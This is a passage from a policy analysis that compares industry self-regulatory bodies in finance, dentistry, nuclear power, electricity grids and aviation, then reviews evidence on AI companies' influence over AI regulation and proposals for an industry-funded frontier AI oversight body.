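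FINRA's members supply most of its money. Its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts operating revenue at $1.66 billion, about 60 per cent of it from regulatory fees. FINRA also gave its members $150 million in rebates that year, roughly twice what it fined them. FINRA aims to break even over time and its investments had done well, so the comparison looks worse than it is. FINRA must also file any fee change with the SEC, which publishes the change for comment.

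Stock exchanges, which are also SROs, have depended much more on individual members for revenue. The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004) reported that one firm supplied about 47 per cent of the National Stock Exchange's transaction charges in 2003, up from 29 per cent the year before. The SEC worried that such a firm could gain influence over its own regulator. An AI body funded equally by three members would start in a similar position, with each supplying a third of its revenue.

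Critics mostly accuse FINRA of weak enforcement. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, has said that fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA can label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that works for securities litigators, thought at least 13 deserved the label. Tuch's count of only 18 investment bankers punished in five and a half years supports the same criticism.

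FINRA brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024 and more than 1,300 in 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Brian Rubin, a lawyer who co-wrote the analysis behind these figures, attributes the decline partly to a strong stock market, a shrinking industry and a preference for settling problems informally. The shrinking industry explains little of the decline, since the number of firms fell by only 2 per cent in 2025 and the number of registered people reached a record.

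Over the same year, total fines, restitution and surrendered profits rose from $87 million to $154 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). A $26 million fine against Robinhood Securities made up about a third of all fines, which would otherwise have fallen. The chief legal officer of Robinhood's parent company sits on FINRA's 2026 board, so a board seat evidently does not guarantee lenient treatment. FINRA barred 187 individuals in 2025 but expelled only one firm.

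### Why the SEC kept the model

The SEC has reviewed self-regulation several times and kept it each time. Its 2004 release gives three main reasons, which go back to Congress in the 1930s. Direct federal regulation of every broker would cost too much, people in the industry understand complicated trading practices, and an SRO can demand ethical conduct beyond what the law requires. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, adds that industry money pays for closer supervision. FINRA or the SEC examines every member at least once every four years.

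The cost argument is strong, since Congress would have to replace more than $1 billion a year. But the SEC was judging a system that it helped to run and that saved it a lot of work. It also cited a major study it had sponsored in the early 1960s, which concluded that SROs naturally protect their members and falter without vigilant oversight. The odd-eighths affair supports that view. The SEC already had the power to overrule the NASD in 1990, but it opened its formal inquiry only in late 1994, after two academics had used price data to expose the problem.

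### Dentists: a state board without a supervisor

In 2003 people without dental licences began whitening teeth in North Carolina's shopping malls and salons for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners. Six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by the state's dentists, and the other two were a hygienist and a consumer.

State law defined dentistry to include removing stains but didn't mention whitening. The board could have asked a court to decide whether whitening counted as dentistry. Instead it sent 47 cease-and-desist letters to 29 whiteners, according to Oyez, a legal archive. Some letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, and the board urged malls not to rent space to whiteners, as McClatchy reported. The whiteners stopped, and makers of over-the-counter whitening products left the state.

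The board used two of the five powers. It stretched its membership boundary to cover a trade that the legislature had not clearly assigned to dentists, and then enforced its own reading without consulting anyone. The board claimed to be protecting consumers, but the Supreme Court noted in *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Examiners v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2015) that few of the complaints warned of harm to customers and that most were mainly about low prices.

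The legal question was whether antitrust law applied, because states may generally restrict competition as they choose. The Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. It held that when active participants in a market control the board that regulates it, the board's members keep the state's immunity from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises the board. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners* (2015) quotes this as the central holding.

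The Court said that active supervision requires a supervisor who reviews the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, has the power to veto or change it, and does not take part in the market. The supervisor must also use its power of review. The NASD's supervisor had ample powers but for years did not use them.

In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the board was a state agency and that this should have settled the matter. He also said that practitioners have run such boards since the nineteenth century, and that courts would struggle to decide how many practitioners on a board give them control of it. His objection has some force, because the Court's test covers only active participants in an industry, and people from outside it can also favour it.

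The ruling did not require any state to change its boards. States could add a supervisor, appoint fewer practitioners or accept the risk of lawsuits, and when Allensworth counted two years later, most boards were still legally required to have a majority of licensed practitioners. An AI body without government backing would have no state immunity, so its members would be subject to antitrust law.

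### Nuclear plants: hostages of each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave its industry at least as much control as the NASD did, yet scholars often judge it a success. American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the standard account. Its title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down all of them.

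Utility executives fill the board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), members' dues fund the organization, and the public has no vote. Every company that operated a nuclear plant joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff borrowed from other utilities. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and grades the plant from 1 to 5.

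INPO relies mostly on embarrassment, since it cannot fine anyone or close a plant. Once a year the chief executives of all the utilities meet in private and learn how one another's plants have done. An executive with a badly run plant has to face the others, whose businesses it endangers. This works best in a small group, as Olson's theory would predict.

Insurance and liability rules reinforce the pressure. The industry's mutual insurer, owned by the utilities, requires INPO membership for cover and takes INPO's grades into account. Federal law also requires every operator to help pay for a large accident at any plant, up to more than $150 million for each reactor it owns. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe $1.5 billion for another company's mistake. Thomas thinks insurance alone would not have been enough. He points out that private insurers offer a nuclear plant only $500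 million of cover, less than a single airliner carries, and that INPO was created only after both insurance and direct regulation had failed to prevent Three Mile Island.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of using embarrassment to enforce standards. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, made few real changes. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two top executives left within months. Rees concludes that INPO depends on the NRC's power to close a plant, but it is less clear that the NRC would have needed INPO.

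Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, and plants went from delivering under 60 per cent of their potential output around 1980 to about 90 per cent in the 2000s. These gains were not all due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked part of the later gain in output to deregulation and mergers. Every operator belongs to INPO, so its effect can't be measured by comparing members with non-members.

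The system has also failed at least once. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had let the plant postpone an inspection largely to spare its owner the cost of an early shutdown. INPO's grades had not prevented the problem, and they remain secret. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold reports INPO had given it in confidence. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also prevents the public from judging how strict INPO's inspections are.

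### Power grids: from a voluntary council to a supervised SRO

A blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada in November 1965. Utilities responded in 1968 by founding the council now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote operating standards that companies followed voluntarily. As in the nuclear industry, one company's failure could hurt all the others, because a fault can spread through a connected grid within minutes.

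On 14 August 2003 a blackout that began in Ohio spread to eight states and Ontario and affected about 50 million people. A joint US-Canadian task force reported in 2004 that FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had let trees grow too close to its power lines and did not realise that its control-room alarms had failed. The task force identified several violations of NERC's standards, none of which carried a penalty. Its first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory.

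Congress authorized compulsory standards in 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. NERC became an SRO supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), with power to impose fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The law covers every user, owner and operator of the main grid, so no company can leave. NERC's trustees must be independent of the industry. Electricity customers ultimately pay its budget, which FERC approves each year, so no utility can threaten to withhold its share. Canadian authorities oversee NERC's work in their own provinces, so it is one of the few SROs that answer to more than one country.

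The industry kept most of the power to write rules. Companies and other interested parties vote on each draft in groups, such as large utilities, small customers and government bodies, and a standard needs a weighted two-thirds majority. Under FERC's regulations, no two groups may control a decision and no single group may block one. FERC can approve a standard or send it back, and it can order NERC to deal with a particular problem, but it cannot write the standard itself.

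FERC has used its power to give NERC orders. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. NERC had no compulsory standard for physical security, so in March 2014 FERC gave it 90 days to propose one, and NERC met the deadline.

NERC was much slower to act on cold weather. After frozen power plants caused blackouts in Texas and the Southwest in February 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended better winter preparation, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another freeze disabled many Texas power plants. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, a large share of them from cold, and compulsory standards followed. The delay may be explained by the interests of generators, which would have had to pay for winter equipment, although FERC also didn't order a standard ten years earlier, when it could have.

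No blackout on the scale of 2003 has hit the region since. That is encouraging but weak evidence that mandatory rules work, because under voluntary rules the region went 38 years between its first great north-eastern blackout and its second.

### Aircraft: when the applicant's employees approve the design

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a government licensing body, and no airliner may carry American passengers without its certificate. It has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking for it. Until 2009, the FAA appointed the Boeing engineers who did this work, and they reported to FAA staff. Under a newer system, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification unit, while the FAA office that oversaw it had around 45.

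Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in the design. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not fully understood the system, partly because Boeing's submissions described it in fragments.

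The transport committee of the US House of Representatives published the most critical account in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, a delay that Boeing classed as potentially catastrophic. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of the result, and none reported it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure. The committee also described FAA managers overruling their own engineers in Boeing's favour on other safety questions.

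Boeing had a clear commercial motive. It wanted airlines to be able to switch pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if such training proved necessary. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm pays its regulator to conceal what the regulator has learned. Boeing did not need to do this because it already employed the people who learned the facts.

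Other inquiries defended the system. A committee appointed by the transport secretary reported in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Commercial flying also became much safer over the decades as delegation grew. The strongest criticism is therefore of how the FAA delegated at Boeing, where it let the company choose the examiners and kept too few staff to check their work.

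Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it, and a manufacturer that interferes with them faces penalties. In 2019 the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. The FAA partly restored that right in September 2025, when its inspectors and Boeing's began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

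### Conditions in the better and worse cases

There are only five cases here, and all are well known. Self-regulatory bodies become well known through disasters or unusual success, so these cases cannot show how often self-regulation fails. Each also changed in several ways at once, which makes it hard to attribute the results to any one condition. The cases are more useful for showing which conditions are not enough on their own.

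| Body | Who could overrule it | Members' losses from one another's failures | Who decided on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASD before 1996 | The SEC, which acted late | Small, and wide spreads paid the dealers | Committees of members |
| North Carolina dental board | Nobody in practice | Small | Practising dentists |
| Nuclear institute | Nobody, but the NRC could close plants | Very large | INPO staff and peers, with the NRC behind them |
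| Grid council before 2007 | Nobody | Large | Nobody |
| Grid body since 2007 | FERC | Large | NERC and regional staff, with FERC review |
| Boeing's certification unit | The FAA, which lacked key facts | Very large for Boeing itself | Boeing employees chosen by Boeing |

Fear of a shared disaster was not enough to prevent failures. Grid companies wanted reliable neighbours, yet FirstEnergy neglected the trees near its power lines because nobody could make it trim them. The prospect of large losses did not make Boeing careful enough with the MAX, which cost it more than $20 billion. Government supervision was not enough either, as the SEC's record with the NASD shows.

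In the two better cases, INPO and the compulsory grid body, members shared large losses, people from outside the company inspected it regularly, and a public agency could compel a stubborn member. Each of the worse cases lacked at least one of these conditions. Public seats on the board seem to have mattered less than reformers usually suppose, since INPO has none. But independent governors are probably worth more where members gain from leniency, as the NASD's dealers did directly. INPO's members gained little from weak standards at other plants.

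Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that a disaster at one developer could bring severe restrictions on all of them. But most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they could lend inspectors to one another without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard the techniques that an inspector would need to see. SAFA, as planned in September, would also have no equivalent of the NRC to step in when peer pressure failed.

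## Studies of who shapes AI policy: interviews, news coding and counts of seats and money

Researchers who study AI policy have interviewed people close to the process, coded news reports, and counted committee seats, meetings and money. Unlike the investigators of Nasdaq's dealers, they have had no subpoenaed memos or recorded phone calls.

### Experts' impressions of industry influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues carried out one of the earliest systematic interview studies of capture in US AI policy. They found interviewees through lists of AI policy specialists, relevant employers, web searches and referrals. Two of the 17 interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and funders, and four with people at European and British think tanks. They did not approach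 anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models, so the companies had no chance to give their side.

Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence, could add others, and said which mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Examples the experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warnings that rules would lose an "arms race" with China; companies' own safety policies offered as a model for law |
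| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying by trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Research funding and access to computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Silence about training data; publicity for favourable uses |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials' deference to engineers and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

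The printed list may have raised the counts by reminding people of channels they would not have thought of.

Agenda-setting is also hard to tell apart from honest persuasion. One interviewee complained that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. The same person recalled a congressional hearing at which former officials, hired by a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer. Legislators who need the information cannot easily get it without the advocacy. Wei and colleagues accept this and consider some industry participation both desirable and inevitable.

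The experts mostly feared weak rules. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One argued that developers had not yet managed to commercialise their products, an argument that is much weaker now. The other thought regulatory barriers mattered little when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, which is still a reasonable argument.

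No expert in the study suggested that companies were then seeking capture through the structure of regulatory bodies. By September 2026 three of the companies were designing a body of their own, so the study is a poor guide to bodies like SAFA. It does show that concern about industry influence didn't depend on such plans.

Most interviewees also did not think US policy had been captured at the time. They might have struggled to agree on a test for capture, since between them they named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and the next most common goal, beneficial use, in seven.

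### What reporters wrote

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, draws on news reports about AI regulation, which seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss. From these reports and earlier research, they drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate.

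They then applied the list to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from a pool researchers had shared in a private forum, and used them to check that the list worked. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Two researchers coded each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

The researchers recorded 249 instances, and found at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters reports. The two most common groups were influence over research and public debate, and evasion of the law. The second group included disregard for existing laws (17 per cent) and self-serving readings of them (14 per cent), although the paper does not state what these are percentages of. Forty-nine articles contained an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. The most frequent arguments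 were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15 articles).

The coding depended heavily on judgement. Before conferring, the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. They could correct oversights by discussing their choices, but another pair of researchers might still have reached a different result.

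The list is also much broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. A company can break a privacy law without diverting a regulator from the public interest, and a minister who repeats an industry argument may simply believe it. Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, although they state that they did not try to measure how much of it occurs. Their recommendation may be justified, but a count of mechanisms in news articles doesn't show that it is.

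The selection of articles also matters, because the researchers kept only Reuters articles with certain words in the headline, including "antitrust", "regulat-" and the names of large technology companies. This search would tend to find companies in legal trouble. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the private forum but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports, and moves between government and industry appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. The experts in the interview study had ranked advocacy second among all the channels. The most likely explanation is that a news agency reports far more on lawsuits than on private dinners because lawsuits produce public documents.

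Interviews can reveal channels of influence that reporters rarely see, but they record what a small group of outsiders believed. News coding records events that somebody checked, but it misses whatever stayed private. Neither method compares a rule before and after a company tried to change it, so neither can show that the company succeeded.

### Seats on the committee that writes Europe's AI standards

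European standards are a better place to look for effects, because the drafts go through a committee with members, votes and a supervisor. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the details through their joint committee, JTC 21. Once the European Commission has approved a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to have met the requirement.

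The committee JTC 21 has no published membership list. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people involved in the committee. Companies employed 54 of them (38 per cent) and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent. Another 16 per cent came from universities and think tanks, and 9 per cent from civil society.

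The Commission told the group that the committee had more than 200 experts, so the search missed at least 57. If the committee had exactly 200, the combined share could be as low as 39 per cent, if none of the missing members came from companies or consultancies, or as high as 68 per cent, if all of them did.

In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that it held no official statistics, and cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Membership may have changed in between, or the "independents" may include consultants whom the campaigners had counted with industry. Outsiders cannot check, because the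 questionnaire results are on a platform that only participants and a few officials can open.

Few of the industry members were frontier developers. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Corporate Europe Observatory identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. It mentioned nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. This is evidence about large technology companies in general, and only partly about the few that train the most capable models.

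A head count also understates a multinational's advantage. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One expert described people from seven countries making similar points before it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society, and 30 of the Dutch committee's 52 members came from industry. The four European organisations that the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment can join discussions but cannot vote.

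Low attendance shrinks the group further. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

#### The dispute over an international standard

Companies tried and failed to use this position in a dispute over the AI Act's standard for quality management. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, and a Microsoft employee had edited it. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt it. A company that already followed it would have had little left to do to comply, which is the advantage Büthe and Mattli found in other industries.

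The international standard defined risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Other members objected, and the committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission, which has seven officials registered as observers on JTC 21, also ruled the standard unsuitable. In February 2025 it reviewed every draft and found problems with their detail and scope. The push for a weak standard therefore failed, but the argument held up work on quality management for more than a year.

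Delay benefits companies that would have to comply. Some people close to the committee suspected large firms of causing it deliberately, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees accused them of the same in AI standards bodies. Nobody has proved this, and any committee would be slow to write technical standards for human rights. But the standards ran so late that in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, so companies gained time whether or not any of them had planned it.

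The Commission defends industry's central role by saying that only people who build AI systems can turn legal requirements into workable specifications. It rejected the campaigners' proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules that bind its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude every company that provides AI. This is a good argument for letting companies take part, but a weaker one for hiding who they are, since publishing a list of participants would not exclude anyone.

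The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission reviews the standards in substance before approving them and is working to bring in more civil society groups, but suggests ways for it to press the standards bodies to be more open. On this evidence, industry had a strong position on JTC 21, but the supervisor used its powers. That is considerably better oversight than the NASD's critics saw from the SEC in 1990.

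### Who had access to the code of practice

Legislators added general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train, to the AI Act late and left the provisions on them vague, as *Regulating AI Agents* explains. A voluntary code of practice therefore had to fill in much of the detail. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the Commission began drafting it in September 2024, and about 1,000 people and organisations signed up to comment.

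The drafting process was unusually open on paper, and the drafters received 354 written submissions on the first draft alone, according to the European Commission. But the companies that would have to follow the code also got "dedicated workshops" with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. The Commission held the first workshop before it had shared a draft with anyone. Participants in that workshop were forbidden to reveal who said what, and other participants in the drafting process received summary minutes. National governments had workshops too, and the chairs later planned to invite civil society groups and companies that build on other firms' models.

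The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI (reported in Euronews, 2025). Meta called the second draft of the rules "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US government also wrote to the Commission to object. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end.

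Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the developers had won "important concessions". He also said that members of parliament had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. His account suggests that the companies did not get everything they asked for, though he helped write the law and has an interest in claiming some success.

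Extra meetings with the companies make sense, since a testing requirement that no developer can carry out protects nobody, but holding the first one before a draft existed is harder to justify. One interviewee in Wei and colleagues' study thought this stage might matter most, because the initial framing determines what later comments can change.

Meta refused to sign the code when it appeared in July 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it.

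### Lobbyists and election money

American lobbying records show the imbalance that Olson's theory predicts. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. One of their interviewees reported a similar pattern in Brussels, where 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the Commission registered that year were with industry.

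Frontier developers' spending on federal lobbying has since grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI spent about $260,000 in 2023, $1.8 million in 2024 and roughly $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also reached about $3 million in 2025, while Meta spent more than $26 million on all subjects. These sums are tiny for companies of this size. They exclude the cost of research, publicity and executives' time, and lobbying reports do not separate AI from a company's other concerns.

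Much more money has gone into elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates). The group opposes candidates who favour strict state rules for AI, and in January 2026 it said it had raised $125 million. Meta committed $65 million to its own committees for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

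Opponents of strict rules lead by more than nine to one on those three figures. The comparison is rough because it mixes donations with pledges and leaves out other donors. Counting all of AI executives' political donations would be even more misleading. Elon Musk, for example, gave about $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues, but he had many reasons besides AI.

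Anthropic's donation supports the reply that "industry" is not a single interest. Like the patrons in Walker's study of citizen groups, a frontier developer paid for a campaign that the public could hardly have organised. Anthropic's critics can answer that the company may expect the safeguards to cost its rivals more. The donation is consistent with either that motive or a sincere wish for the safeguards, and in both cases the public gets an advocate only for rules that one large developer is willing to support.

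### What the public says it wants

Polls find broad support for regulation, though the results depend on the wording. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. This is stronger evidence than most polls provide, because both options stated a drawback. In the same survey, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to run safety tests.

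British results are similar but easier to overstate. Birhane and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as finding that 72 per cent of people needed stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. The survey asked what would make people more comfortable, and 72 per cent chose laws and regulation, up from 62 per cent two years earlier. Someone already fairly comfortable could give that answer. When asked a more direct question, 88 per cent said it was important that government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

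A survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, also published in 2025, found that 70 per cent of people thought AI needed regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries that year, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, the two least trusted of the four.

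These polls cannot settle what a particular safety test should require, and few voters choose a candidate because of AI policy. A legislator could reasonably conclude that people want rules but will not notice how strict the rules are. What Wilson called client politics would then determine the details.

#### Individuals' comments in two consultations

Ordinary people sometimes comment on the details. In December 2024 the British government asked whether AI companies should be free to train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out, which was the government's preferred option. It received more than 11,500 responses. Of those who used the online form, 3 per cent supported that option and 88 per cent wanted companies to get a licence in every case. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

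The individuals who responded had powerful allies with much to lose, including newspapers, publishers, record labels and musicians as famous as Paul McCartney and Elton John. The episode fits Dwidar's finding that agencies respond to varied coalitions. It offers less hope for questions such as how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, where no established industry stands to lose income.

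The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, many of them from individuals who objected to the use of copyrighted work. OpenAI and Google had asked the government to protect their freedom to train on such work. The plan, published that July, did not mention copyright, so neither the individuals nor the companies got what they had asked for on this subject.

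### Laws that passed over industry's objections

Companies have also lost some important contests. They fought to keep general-purpose models out of the EU's AI Act, but the final law covers these models. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although large technology companies and investors had supported the ban. California enacted a frontier AI safety law that September, with Anthropic in favour and industry groups against. New York enacted its own in December.

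These results show that AI companies do not always get their way, but their lobbying may still have had an effect, because opposition often changes what a law contains. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. New York's governor signed her state's law only after negotiating amendments that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The earlier versions may have been too strict, so the changes alone do not prove capture. But California's law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million and caps the fine at $1 million per violation, so the fine for a single violation is always less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue.

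## The industry's own bodies: from the Frontier Model Forum to the planned standards authority

Companies that want to shape a law must still get it through a legislature, but they have more control over bodies they run themselves. Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed a stronger body under government supervision, but the plan stalled. Three companies then began designing a body with no supervisor, and six signed a White House agreement to police themselves.

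### A forum of six companies

Amazon and Meta have since joined the Frontier Model Forum's founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum has the US non-profit tax status used by trade associations, although its *Our mission* states that it does not lobby. Its members fund it through fees and fill its board. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each company. At least four work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy.

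The founders also promised in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* to set up an outside advisory board within months, with members from "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The annual report names the directors but no advisers.

The forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is roughly what OpenAI alone spent on federal lobbying in 2025, and it comes to $500,000 per member. FINRA took in about $520,000 per member firm in 2025, but most of its members are small brokerages, while the forum's include some of the largest companies in the world.

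To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. If open-weight models trail the leaders by about four months, as Mozilla estimated in September, several open-weight developers would pass this test. Admission would then depend on their safety records, which leaves much more to the forum's judgement.

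Most of the forum's output is written guidance on topics such as how to test for dangerous capabilities and when to use outside assessors. It also supports a $12 million AI Safety Fund, paid for by its founders and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant supported a 322-question test of whether AI models can solve practical problems in virus research, which is available to regulators and academics. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing. The forum then took over, so a body run by developers now awards money for research into the dangers of their products.

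In March 2025 the forum's members agreed to tell one another about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models. That month the forum also proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: public, shared only with trusted experts, and kept inside the company. There are good reasons to keep such results from people who might misuse them, but the firms drafted the tiers themselves, and Laffont and Tirole's model suggests that firms gain most from influence over what stays hidden.

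The forum's three mandates are best practice, research and information sharing. None includes inspecting or penalising members, so its guidance matters mainly if somebody else adopts it. The forum says it played a key role in developing frontier AI frameworks, in which a company explains which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them. California's 2025 law requires each large developer to write and publish its own framework. The legislature may have chosen this approach because it was the best practice available, but developers had designed it.

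### Hassabis's proposal and the plan for SEC supervision

In mid-July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his plan for a body with more power. Weeks earlier, a government order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Developers thus had a reason to want predictable rules, even strict ones.

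Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes a proposed private body modeled on FINRA, funded by industry and accountable to the US government. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, and the body would test them for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry. Independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Hassabis did not reserve seats for consumers or for people abroad.

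The accounts differ on how early developers would share their models. Axios reports up to 30 days before release, whereas Kahn reports at least 30 days. Under Axios's version, a developer could comply by sharing a model the night before release.

The body would also set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier, so it would control who qualifies for membership. Hassabis expected developers to welcome the frontier label as a mark of prestige. Kahn points out that a test required for sale in the United States would miss a model built abroad for military use, which could still endanger everyone.

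Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials before he published. According to Büthe and Mattli, a company gains most at this early stage. Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded politely. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had generally opposed AI regulation, preferred it to direct federal control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory, with independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for a stricter system, in which a government agency could block unsafe models as the FAA can ground aircraft.

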